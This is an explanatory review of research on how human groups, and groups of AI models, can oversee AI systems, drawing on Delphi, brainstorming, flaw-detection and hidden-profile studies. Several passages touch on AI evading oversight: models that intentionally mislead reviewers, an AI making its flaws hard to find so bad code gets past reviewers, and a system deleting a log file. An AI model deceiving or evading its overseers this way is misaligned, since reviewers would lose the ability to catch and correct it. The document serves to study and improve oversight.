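# What Groupware and Delphi Research Says About Human Groups Overseeing AI

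## What an overseeing group does and how its performance is measured

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system does or produces, with the power to correct, reject or stop it. One person can do this, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written scan report or an engineer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. An organisation can also give the job to a group. Since the 1950s, many studies have tested whether procedures and software let several people judge better than they do alone. Much of this research is older than today's AI systems. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what the group is compared with.

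*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the work of "one or more people" who monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. It divides this work into at least three layers: someone overrides single outputs as they appear, developers look at patterns over days or weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. The power to intervene matters as much as monitoring, because people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so give only an illusion of control. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they noted a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

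*Scalable oversight* is a narrower term for methods meant to let people reliably supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human checking while training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Both problems still appear in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which notes that an AI agent may work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Hiring more reviewers is an obvious answer to the first problem but may not solve the second, since ten people who cannot follow a proof may be no better at checking it than one.

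### Why one reviewer is no longer enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

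The number is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators time human professionals on each task, fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time, and read off the point where the curve crosses 50%. So the work week describes how hard the task is. The model itself is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it gets right. A reviewer who checked such a piece of work by redoing it would need about a week, and by then the model could have produced several more. (Checking can be far cheaper than redoing, of course. A test suite can pass or fail a program in seconds.)

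The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that factor applied to a horizon of one 40-hour work week, the true value could be anywhere from about 17 hours, which is still more than a day's work, to about 92.

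The tasks behind the headline number also have answers that a program can check, and models do worse on tasks where somebody has to judge the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is closing, though. On the evaluation-design task, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Since much of oversight is judging, people can still contribute to it for now.

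METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task, for METR, is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. So the tasks that are growing longer are hard to divide among a group. Whether checking them is easier to divide is an open question.

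The volume of work may overwhelm reviewers before its difficulty does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code changes in 2,135 open-source software repositories run by AI developers or devoted to AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. About 80% of the changes with no detected AI use still got a review from another human, the same share as before. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use. Cleaner code could explain part of the decline, and Bodkin and colleagues call the drop only "suggestive" of reduced attention. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses the scalable oversight protocols from the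 research literature in production.

### Four jobs for a group

Overseeing an AI system is too broad a task to test. It consists of narrower jobs with different criteria for success.

An overseeing group may do four kinds of task. In finding flaws, reviewers go through code, a research paper or a safety argument and list what is wrong. A researcher who planted the errors can count how many the reviewers caught. In estimating, the group puts a number on something, such as the chance that a model would help a novice make a weapon. Its score is the distance between that number and the true value, if the true value ever becomes known. In choosing, the group picks among options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, or accepting answer A or answer B. In monitoring, the group watches a running system, where most of the time nothing happens. Researchers compare the failures people caught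 with the false alarms they raised. Delay also matters, because a correct alarm after the damage is done is of little use.

A procedure that helps with one job may do nothing for another. Averaging works on numbers, but nobody can average two lists of bugs.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from two research traditions. The older began at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer kept seven experts apart and asked them repeatedly how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. This work grew into the Delphi method, in which an anonymous panel answers questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The final result is a statistical summary of the panel's answers instead of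 a vote or a speech.

Murray Turoff connected Delphi to the second tradition. Around 1970, while working for the US government's Office of Emergency Preparedness, he ran a Delphi over a computer network so that panellists could answer when it suited them and see the summary immediately. He later built some of the first computer conferencing systems at the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

In the 1980s, Jay Nunamaker's group at the University of Arizona built meeting rooms in which every participant had a keyboard. Participants could all type ideas at once, usually anonymously, and then rate or vote on them. Researchers call this software a group support system, or an electronic meeting system. They ran many experiments on it through the 1990s, and large companies, including IBM, installed their own rooms.

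Forecasting tournaments came later, when the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid university teams from 2011 to 2015 to collect probability forecasts of world events from thousands of volunteers. IARPA scored each forecast once the outcome was known. The tournaments provided a long run of real questions with real answers, which Delphi studies had often lacked.

### What a group could do, and what it does

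The social psychologist Ivan Steiner gave this research its basic bookkeeping in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972):

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if it made the best possible use of its members' abilities on the task. Process losses are the gap between that and what the group actually achieves. Steiner attributed them to loss of motivation, when members try less hard than they would alone, and loss of coordination, when members try hard but get in each other's way, as when five people have something to say and only one can talk.

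The equation requires a figure for the potential, which depends on how the task combines people's efforts. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a particular flaw. If one sighting is enough, the group fails only when all three miss the flaw, a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The potential is therefore about 78%. If the three hold a meeting and catch such flaws only 60% of the time, the process loss is about 18 percentage points.

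If the same three reviewers report a flaw only when each has spotted it independently, the group's potential drops to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Steiner called the first kind of task disjunctive, because one capable member can succeed for the group, and the second conjunctive, because the weakest member sets the limit. Requiring unanimity before anyone may raise an alarm therefore wastes most of the reviewers' ability even before they meet, and good meeting practice cannot restore it.

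Steiner's equation has no term for gains, such as an idea that occurs to someone only because of what a colleague said. Researchers studying meeting software later added one. Experimenters can observe only the group's result and the results of people working separately, so their estimates of the potential, gains and losses depend on how they combine the separate results.

### Four yardsticks

Researchers compare a group's performance with four baselines. The first two are how well the group's *average member* and *best member* do alone. The third is the *nominal group*, which is the same number of people working separately, with their results pooled and duplicates removed. The fourth is the numerical equivalent of the nominal group, the *statistical average* of people's separate estimates.

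An invented case shows how far they can differ. A researcher plants 20 flaws in a program. Three reviewers, working alone, find 6, 8 and 10 of them, and their pooled lists contain 15 different flaws. Their guesses at the total number of flaws are 12, 18 and 33. Three other reviewers, equally able, do both tasks in a meeting. They find 12 flaws and agree on a total of 16.

| | Flaws found (more is better) | Error in the estimated total (less is better) |
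|---|---|---|
| Average member | 8 | 7.7 |
| Best member | 10 | 2 |
| Nominal group | 15 | does not apply |
| Statistical average | does not apply | 1 |
| The meeting | 12 | 4 |

Anyone who likes meetings can truthfully report that this one found 50% more flaws than the average reviewer. Anyone who dislikes them can report, just as truthfully, that it missed a fifth of what three people at separate desks would have found. On the estimate the meeting beats the average member again, but loses to the best member and also to plain arithmetic. (The arithmetic does so well here because the guesses fall on both sides of 20. Had all three been too low, the average would have been too low as well.)

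The fair benchmark depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. Beating the average member is a weak test, since the organisation pays three people to meet and would pay only one to work alone. The nominal group and the statistical average cost about as much as the meeting, so they are usually better tests of whether the discussion was worthwhile.

A group can outperform its average member and still do worse than its best one, who is often hard to identify. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, five people answered 100 difficult exam questions without help. One of them scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. On a second task, with five different people, the gap was 89% to 49%. Differences that wide over 100 questions are not luck. If 57% is the mean of the other four on the first task, the average member scored about 62%. A group that reached 70% by discussion would have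 beaten that average but fallen 14 points short of its best member. Bowman and colleagues could identify the best member only because they had an answer key, which an overseeing group seldom has. It may have to guess from reputation or confidence, and either can mislead.

### How far laboratory groups resemble overseers

Many experiments on groups used university students who had never met, gave them a task of an hour or less, and attached no consequences to the result. People who oversee an AI system are more likely to be specialists. They know each other, have managers and deadlines, and do the job for months. These differences do not all affect results in the same direction.

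Some findings from experiments on students should apply to professionals with little change. Professionals also cannot usefully talk at the same time, and their errors also cancel when they are in opposite directions. Findings about motivation and candour are less certain to apply. An engineer might lose something by contradicting the head of the project, while a student loses nothing by contradicting a stranger, so experiments on students could easily understate the value of anonymity. A professional whose name is on the approval may also work harder than a student who is there for course credit.

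Laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people watch for AI failures. An experimenter who has only an hour must make failures fairly common to have anything to measure. A real system may run for weeks without one, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They add that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, a pressure that few experiments reproduce.

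The need for an answer key is harder to get around. Researchers have to know the right answer to score a group, so they can't test the case that worries people most, in which the AI system can find the answer and no human can. Bowman and colleagues use a workaround called sandwiching. They pick tasks on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, let the participants work with the model, and use the experts (or, in their own trial, an existing answer key) only to mark the result. Participants with the model's help beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points. But the sample began with only ten people over two tasks, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the top scorer on each because someone who outperforms the model without help can't represent an overseer who is less capable than the model.

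In the older experiments, such as those with students in an Arizona meeting room, group members might have been tired or shy, but the material they reviewed was also not produced to mislead them. Bowman and colleagues say that scalable oversight must eventually handle models that act "intentionally to mislead us," and decades of research on cooperative groups give little direct evidence about such models.

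## Do more people find more flaws?

Finding flaws is the group job that needs the least coordination, because members do not have to agree. Each reviewer writes a list, someone merges the lists and removes duplicates, and a real flaw counts even if only one person saw it.

A single reviewer misses many flaws that others could find. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) asked people to inspect interface designs and comment on what was wrong with them. In four experiments, individual evaluators found only between 20% and 51% of the problems. To address this, Nielsen and Molich merged several evaluators' lists.

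### The detection formula

How much does merging help? The earlier calculation for three reviewers with a 40% chance each works for any number of reviewers and any chance. If each of *n* reviewers has a probability *p* of spotting a given flaw, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to 11 studies. Researchers watched people use a program in five of the studies, and evaluators inspected an interface in the other six. The curves mostly fitted well. The value of *p* averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58.

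| Chance that one reviewer spots the flaw | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 69 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 65% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Returns diminish quickly when flaws are easy to see. If each reviewer has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw (*p* = 0.31), the fifth reviewer adds about 7 percentage points to the share of flaws found, and the tenth adds about 1. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that on a medium-sized software project the ratio of benefit to cost peaks at four evaluations, though up to 16 would still be worth paying for. More evaluations are worthwhile when missing a flaw would do more harm than missing a usability problem.

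The 84% is also an average, and a particular group of five can do much worse. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users of a system and then drew random sets from the results. Some sets of five revealed 99% of the problems, and others only 55%. The worst set of ten revealed 80%, and the worst set of 20 revealed 95%.

Reviewers' expertise can matter more than their number. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. On average, a single evaluator with no special training found 22% of its problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist in both usability and that kind of interface found 60%. By the formula, two of these double specialists together should find about 82%, while it would take seven or eight untrained evaluators to find the same share. Even this comparison overstates how well the untrained evaluators do, because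 the curve fitted to their results levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists level off at 16. A few of the problems may have been nearly invisible to anyone without training, in which case recruiting more untrained people would hardly have helped.

### Flaws that are hard to see

The formula uses one *p* for all the flaws in a product. Nielsen and Landauer knew that some flaws are easier to see than others, but judged that a single average was accurate enough for practical purposes. However, using an average can make the predictions badly wrong. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which each reviewer has a 61% chance of seeing, and 50 hard ones, which each reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing. The average is still 0.31, so the formula predicts that five reviewers will find 84 of the 100 flaws. They will actually find about 52, nearly all of the easy ones and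 two or three of the hard ones. Fifteen reviewers will find about 57, but the formula predicts more than 99.

When 15 people tried out an office software package, they ran into 145 different problems, 76 of which affected only one person each. Nielsen and Landauer took this as a sign that more problems remained, and used their model to estimate a total of 166. Because so many problems affected only one person, the true total could well be higher.

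Reviewers seldom know how much they have missed, but the overlap between their lists gives a clue. If two people find mostly the same flaws, there may be few left. Nielsen and Landauer give a simple way to calculate this:

*p* = 2 − (different flaws found by two reviewers together ÷ average found by one)

total flaws = average found by one ÷ *p*

If two reviewers find 10 flaws each and 16 different ones between them, the chance that a reviewer finds a given flaw (*p*) is 2 − 16/10, or 0.4. The estimated total is then 10/0.4, or 25 flaws, so nine are still missing. An overseeing group without an answer key could use this estimate to decide when to stop looking.

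But the method fails in the imaginary program with 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Two reviewers would find about 31 flaws each and 43 between them. They would calculate a total of 52 and conclude that about eight were left, when 57 were. Their lists overlap because both found the easy flaws, so the overlap is almost no help in estimating the number of hard ones. An AI system trying to get bad code past its reviewers would have a strong reason to make its flaws hard to find.

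If each reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing a flaw, a panel needs 69 reviewers for an even chance of catching it and 299 for a 95% chance. If training or a better tool raised the 1% to 10%, seven reviewers would be enough for an even chance. If the chance is zero because nobody on the panel understands the relevant mathematics, the size of the panel makes no difference.

All these figures for *p* come from usability work. Nielsen and Landauer note that the same kind of model had described the discovery of ordinary programming bugs under some conditions, but that doesn't give a value of *p* for subtle errors in AI-written code. That value may also be falling. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found that human reviewers now write far fewer comments per line of code. If this reflects less attention, *p* is lower for each reviewer, even where the number of reviewers has stayed the same.

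### What happens when the searchers talk

The formula applies to people who search separately. Many organisations prefer to put them in a room together because they expect one person's remark to prompt another's idea. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

In a 1958 experiment, people brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The pooled lists of four people working alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the lists of the real groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups, whose members work alone and pool their results, did better in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. A meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming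 Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), confirmed that talking groups produce fewer and worse ideas, and found that the loss is greater in larger groups.

There were three possible explanations. People might work less hard because they expect others to do the work (free riding). They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of looking foolish or offensive (evaluation apprehension). Or they might lose ideas while waiting to speak, because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). All three happen in an ordinary meeting, so Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate their effects.

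Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether free riding explained the loss. Forty-eight schoolboys brainstormed for 15 minutes, alone or in fours, about relations between Germans and foreign workers. Diehl and Stroebe told half the boys that they would compare each boy's output with someone else's, and the other half that they would count only the pooled total. If free riding were the explanation, individual scoring should have brought the real groups up to the level of the nominal groups, which combined the ideas of boys working alone. Individual scoring raised the real groups from about 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the nominal groups from 65 to 84, and the gap remained.

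Fear of being judged turned out to be real too. Students who brainstormed alone about how to improve life in the suburbs produced about 63 ideas each when nobody was watching. They produced 31 when they believed that judges sat behind a one-way mirror, and 37 when they expected other students to see them on film. Yet when Diehl and Stroebe made both groups and solitary students nervous in a third experiment, the nominal groups still came out far ahead. If members of a group were already holding back out of fear, the extra threat should have hurt them less than it hurt people working alone, and the experiment found no reliable difference of that kind. (It was a small experiment, and Diehl and Stroebe admit that it could have missed one.)

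The last experiment dealt with waiting. Diehl and Stroebe could not let four people in a room all talk at once, so they made people who were working alone take turns. Each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights, one for each member of the "group". When somebody spoke, that person's light came on in every room. In two of the conditions students could speak only when all the lights were off, and in a third they could ignore the lights.

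| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Real group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait for a light to go out before speaking halved the number of ideas people produced, even when they could not hear the others. With only three groups in each condition, the differences among the three turn-taking conditions mean little, but the gap between those conditions and the other two is very large. A shortage of time does not explain the gap, because the real groups talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people cannot develop the next idea while they have to remember one they are waiting to say. More than 30 years later, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in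 *Group Creativity*, still named turn-taking as the most important cause of the loss.

People reviewing software in a meeting have to wait their turn to speak, just as these students did. But free riding might be a bigger problem for the reviewers, because reading several thousand lines of code takes a lot of effort. Diehl and Stroebe argued that free riding did little harm in their experiments because suggesting an idea takes almost no effort.

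### Typing instead of talking

If waiting is the problem, a computer can remove it. Connolly and Jessup's *The Effects of Interaction Frequency* describes the University of Arizona's brainstorming program. Each participant sits at a terminal that shows a question, such as what to do about campus parking. The participant types a suggestion of up to five lines, sends it off, and immediately receives another file with the same question and somebody else's suggestion. The participant adds a comment or a new idea, sends that file off, and receives another at random. The files grow into loose chains of ideas that anyone who receives them can scroll through.

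Everybody types at once, so nobody has to wait for a turn, but people still see each other's ideas. The organisers can leave out names, which should reduce the fear of being judged.

Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, had 120 students in Ontario brainstorm in groups of two, four and six, and 144 in Arizona in groups of six and 12. Each group brainstormed both by talking and by typing. The larger groups produced more ideas, and more good ones, when they typed. The method made less difference in the smaller groups. We would expect this if typing helps by removing the wait to speak, because people wait longer in a group of 12 than in a pair.

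Outperforming a spoken meeting is a low bar, though, because people working alone had done it for decades. *Computer Brainstorms* (Dennis and Valacich, 1993) used a tougher comparison, testing electronic groups against nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled. Electronic groups of 12 produced more ideas than nominal groups of 12, but there was no difference between groups of six.

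Dennis and Valacich thought people in the electronic groups gave one another ideas and avoided repeating what was already on the screen. The detection formula shows why repetition matters more in a large group. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and each reviewer has a 31% chance of seeing each one. Six people working alone will make about 186 reports of 89 different flaws, so about half are duplicates. Twelve people will make about 372 reports of 99 flaws, and nearly three quarters are duplicates. With a shared list, reviewers could have spent the time they used on duplicates looking elsewhere.

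### The dispute over electronic groups

*Electronic Brainstorming* (Pinsonneault and colleagues, 1999) compared nominal groups, talking groups, and electronic groups with and without names. Some groups had worked together before, and some topics were sensitive. Overall, the nominal groups beat the other three. Even in conditions that should have favoured the software, they did at least as well as the electronic groups. Pinsonneault and colleagues called the software's benefit an "illusion of productivity". People feel productive in a group, and researchers who rely on what participants say about a session can fall for the same illusion.

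Dennis and Valacich agreed in their reply, *Electronic Brainstorming: Illusions and Patterns of Productivity* (1999), that the benefits are an illusion for small groups, whose members may do better working alone. For large groups, they held that the software clearly beats both talking and working alone. They cited, among others, the paper by Gallupe and colleagues, but it compared the software only with talking, so it can't show that the software beats working alone. Dennis and Valacich's own experiment with groups of 12 is better evidence. Pinsonneault and colleagues answered in *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* (1999) that the evidence for groups of nine or more was still too limited to settle the matter.

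There are reasons to expect a close contest. Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, a meta-analysis of 21 articles, list the forces at work. Typing can be slower than speaking, and other people's ideas can interrupt a train of thought as well as start one. Connolly and Jessup saw both effects of sharing in an experiment with groups of three. Groups that swapped files every two minutes produced about 30 original ideas, against 24 for nominal groups, a difference too small to rule out chance. Their members also felt more hurried and less able to concentrate. Groups that swapped every ten minutes, which Connolly and Jessup had expected to do best, produced only 17. (The figure for nominal groups is shaky, because Connolly and Jessup assembled 30 of these groups from the work of just 12 people.)

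The two sides eventually ran an experiment together, reported in *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis, Pinsonneault and colleagues, 2008). They varied the size of the groups and how much members could gain from one another's ideas, and found no sign of free riding. The outcome depended on time, with nominal groups producing more ideas at the start of the session and electronic groups producing more at the end. Dennis and colleagues advise giving electronic groups at least 30 minutes.

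For a panel of three to six reviewers, the best-supported procedure is also the simplest, which is to have them search alone and then merge their lists. A panel of a dozen might gain from a shared list, especially in a long session. The results on timing suggest that reviewers should search alone first and see the shared list only when they start finding few new flaws, though none of these experiments tested that sequence on software flaws.

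### Choosing from a long list

A longer list helps only if someone then picks out the entries that matter. In *Productivity is not enough*, an experiment by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), nominal groups again produced more ideas than talking groups, and more original ones. But Rietzschel and Nijstad's review found that groups are poor at choosing among their ideas. In several studies, the ideas they selected were no better than the average idea on their list. They tended to prefer ideas that looked feasible over original ones, and individuals have the same bias.

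A team sorting a merged list of flaws could make a similar mistake and drop a strange entry that only one reviewer reported, which may be the kind of hard flaw the extra reviewers were there to find. Rietzschel and Nijstad note that groups usually do well when people can recognise a correct answer once somebody has produced it. This gives flaws an advantage over ideas for a better car park, because a reviewer who can make the program crash in front of the others can show that the flaw is real without a vote.

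## Why groups miss facts that only one member knows

Merging lists of flaws works because each flaw counts by itself. But deciding whether to approve a system requires weighing the facts against one another, and a few missing facts can reverse the decision.

Suppose three reviewers all know the same four reasons to approve an AI system. Each also knows two reasons against it that the others have not seen, perhaps because one read the code, one read the logs and one talked to users. If all the reasons carry equal weight, each reviewer sees four for and two against, and votes to approve. Together, though, they know four reasons for and six against, so they should reject it. Because the vote is unanimous, it doesn't reveal the mistake. The reviewers will find the right answer only if they tell one another what they know.

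Psychologists call a decision a *hidden profile* when the best option becomes apparent only if members pool facts that each holds alone. In the original experiment, run by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, groups of four chose among three candidates for political office. Each candidate had 16 characteristics, and each member read about only ten of them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) reused the design in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. In one version, the best candidate has eight good points and four bad ones, but each member sees all the bad points and only two of the good ones. The main rival has four of each, and each member sees all four good points and only one bad one. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 67% of members preferred the rival before the discussion, and most groups still chose a weaker candidate after it.

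### Why the facts stay hidden

Groups miss facts that only one member knows partly because only one person can mention them. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A shared fact goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out, so it has an 87.5% chance of coming up. A fact that only one reviewer knows has a 50% chance. On average, the reviewers will mention 3.5 of the four shared reasons to approve and three of the six reasons to reject that only one reviewer knows, so the discussion will favour approval even though nobody has hidden anything.

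*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and found that groups spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones. The imbalance was even greater on tasks without a provably correct answer, which probably include most decisions about whether an AI system is safe enough to release.

People also give more weight to a fact that somebody else can confirm. If a reviewer says that the system passed its safety tests, the other two can confirm it, but if she says that she saw it delete a log file, they have only her word for it. Lightle and colleagues note that a group may regard its caution about such claims as entirely reasonable, and sometimes it is, because the reviewer could have misread the log.

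Early preferences make this problem worse. All three reviewers arrive ready to approve, and once they discover that they agree, they see little left to discuss. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that people also judge facts by whether those facts fit their first preference. A reviewer who already favours approval may therefore hear about the deleted log file and decide it doesn't matter much.

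### What members forget

In a typical hidden-profile experiment, people study their facts, hand back the sheet and discuss the choice from memory. Lightle and colleagues tested how much relying on memory matters by letting 24 students keep their sheets in the last two of five rounds. They paid the students according to the quality of the candidates their groups chose. With the sheets, all 12 groups chose the best candidate. Without them, only 2 of 18 did, which is worse than guessing. The students had remembered about a third of what they read. Even if they had shared every fact they remembered, they would have needed to remember 58% for an even chance of success.

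A second experiment cut the list from 16 characteristics per candidate to seven. The students now remembered 85% of their facts correctly, enough for groups to succeed about 78% of the time if they shared everything. The real groups succeeded in 14 of 40 decisions (35%), about the same as guessing.

Much of the gap came from students misremembering facts. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the group corrected it 88% of the time, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had read. Since the shared facts favoured the wrong candidate, the corrections did too. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected mistakes about private facts equally often. Students also tended to forget unfavourable facts about the candidate they preferred, but this explained at most 5.5 percentage points of the gap.

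Notes probably help less than the perfect score with sheets suggests. Lightle and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which every group succeeded with its information in hand. The facts in their experiment were also just ratings of positive, neutral or negative, and the students had a formula for adding them up. Still, bringing notes takes little effort. A reviewer who brings the log to the meeting does not have to remember what was in it, and the others can check it.

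### How much groups lose

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), a meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, covers 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information. It made no difference whether they communicated face to face or by computer.

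That last result may seem surprising, since typing helps large groups produce more ideas. Alan Dennis offered an explanation in a 1996 paper subtitled "You can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think". In his experiment, groups that used meeting software exchanged more information than groups that talked, but they did not make better decisions, because they made little use of that information.

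These experiments were designed so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. They show how badly groups do in that situation, but not how often real review panels face it. When the shared facts point to the right answer, a group loses little by dwelling on them. But a panel can't tell whether its shared facts are misleading until its members have pooled what they know.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch looked at a wider range of teams and tasks. Teams performed better when members shared more of the facts that others lacked, with a correlation of 0.50. General openness, such as keeping colleagues up to date, had a correlation of 0.32 with performance. But sharing of either kind was only weakly related (0.21) to objective measures of performance such as profits or simulation scores, so the benefit may be smaller than the first two correlations suggest.

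They also found that teams shared more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. So the teams with the most to gain from sharing information shared the least. This is a problem for an oversight panel that deliberately recruits a security engineer, a biologist and a lawyer, each to judge a different part of a system.

### What helps

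A simple remedy is to tell all members which of them knows about which topic. In a 1995 experiment with a fictional murder case, Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum gave each group member extra clues about one suspect. Groups brought up more of the unshared clues when everyone knew who the expert on each suspect was. Telling each expert privately was not enough. Perhaps knowing that a member is an expert partly makes up for nobody else being able to confirm what that member says.

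Structured discussion also helps. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined, some groups were told to share information or to review all of it before deciding, and others followed a format that made sure everyone took part. These groups shared more information than groups that talked freely.

In a 1996 study by Andrea Hollingshead, groups that had to rank all the options were more likely to find the best one than groups that only had to pick one, because ranking made them discuss options that nobody liked at first. Ranking would do little for a panel that can only approve or reject, but it might help if the panel also had to consider a limited release or a delay for more tests.

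Genuine disagreement helps too. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups did better when their members initially preferred different options, even if nobody preferred the right one. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task, in which teams chose an airline pilot. Only seven of the 25 all-human teams chose the best candidate, and six of those had a member who preferred that candidate from the start.

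The three reviewers in the opening example have no dissenter, so someone would have to appoint one. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. But they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that a devil's advocate may help less when the misleading facts are more persuasive.

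### Adding an AI system to the group

Zercher and colleagues also gave some teams a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. Alex had all the facts about the pilots in some teams and only one member's share in others, where it recommended a weaker candidate. The teams did not know which facts it had. Teams with the fully informed chatbot decided more accurately than all-human teams. Teams with the partly informed chatbot did no better than all-human teams, choosing correctly in 8 of 28 cases.

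So the chatbot helped when it already had all the facts the group needed. An overseeing panel can't count on that, and it would be unwise to take the facts from the system it is reviewing. But an AI system can also help without those facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found that an AI facilitator with no facts about the options raised the success rate of three-person groups from 33% to 57%.

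### Groups made up of AI models

An organisation might instead give the review to several AI models, each with part of the evidence. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks they built. A single model with all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time, but when the same facts were divided among a group of models, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%.

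Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. On the same tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of groups of GPT-4.1 models from 0.8% to 23.3%, while the model with all the facts reached 73.3%. The model was better than people at using complete information, but its groups gained slightly less from discussion.

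Li and colleagues then changed the way the models discussed 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra model summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each model shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then all weigh the evidence and vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each model's facts all go into its first message | 93% | 98% |

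The models could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. Telling GPT-4.1 models to share everything helped only partly, raising their accuracy to 47% on the three tasks that people had also tried. Appointing a dissenter roughly doubled the accuracy of a GPT-4.1 group, to 49%, but cut that of a Gemini 2.5 Flash group from 89% to 31%.

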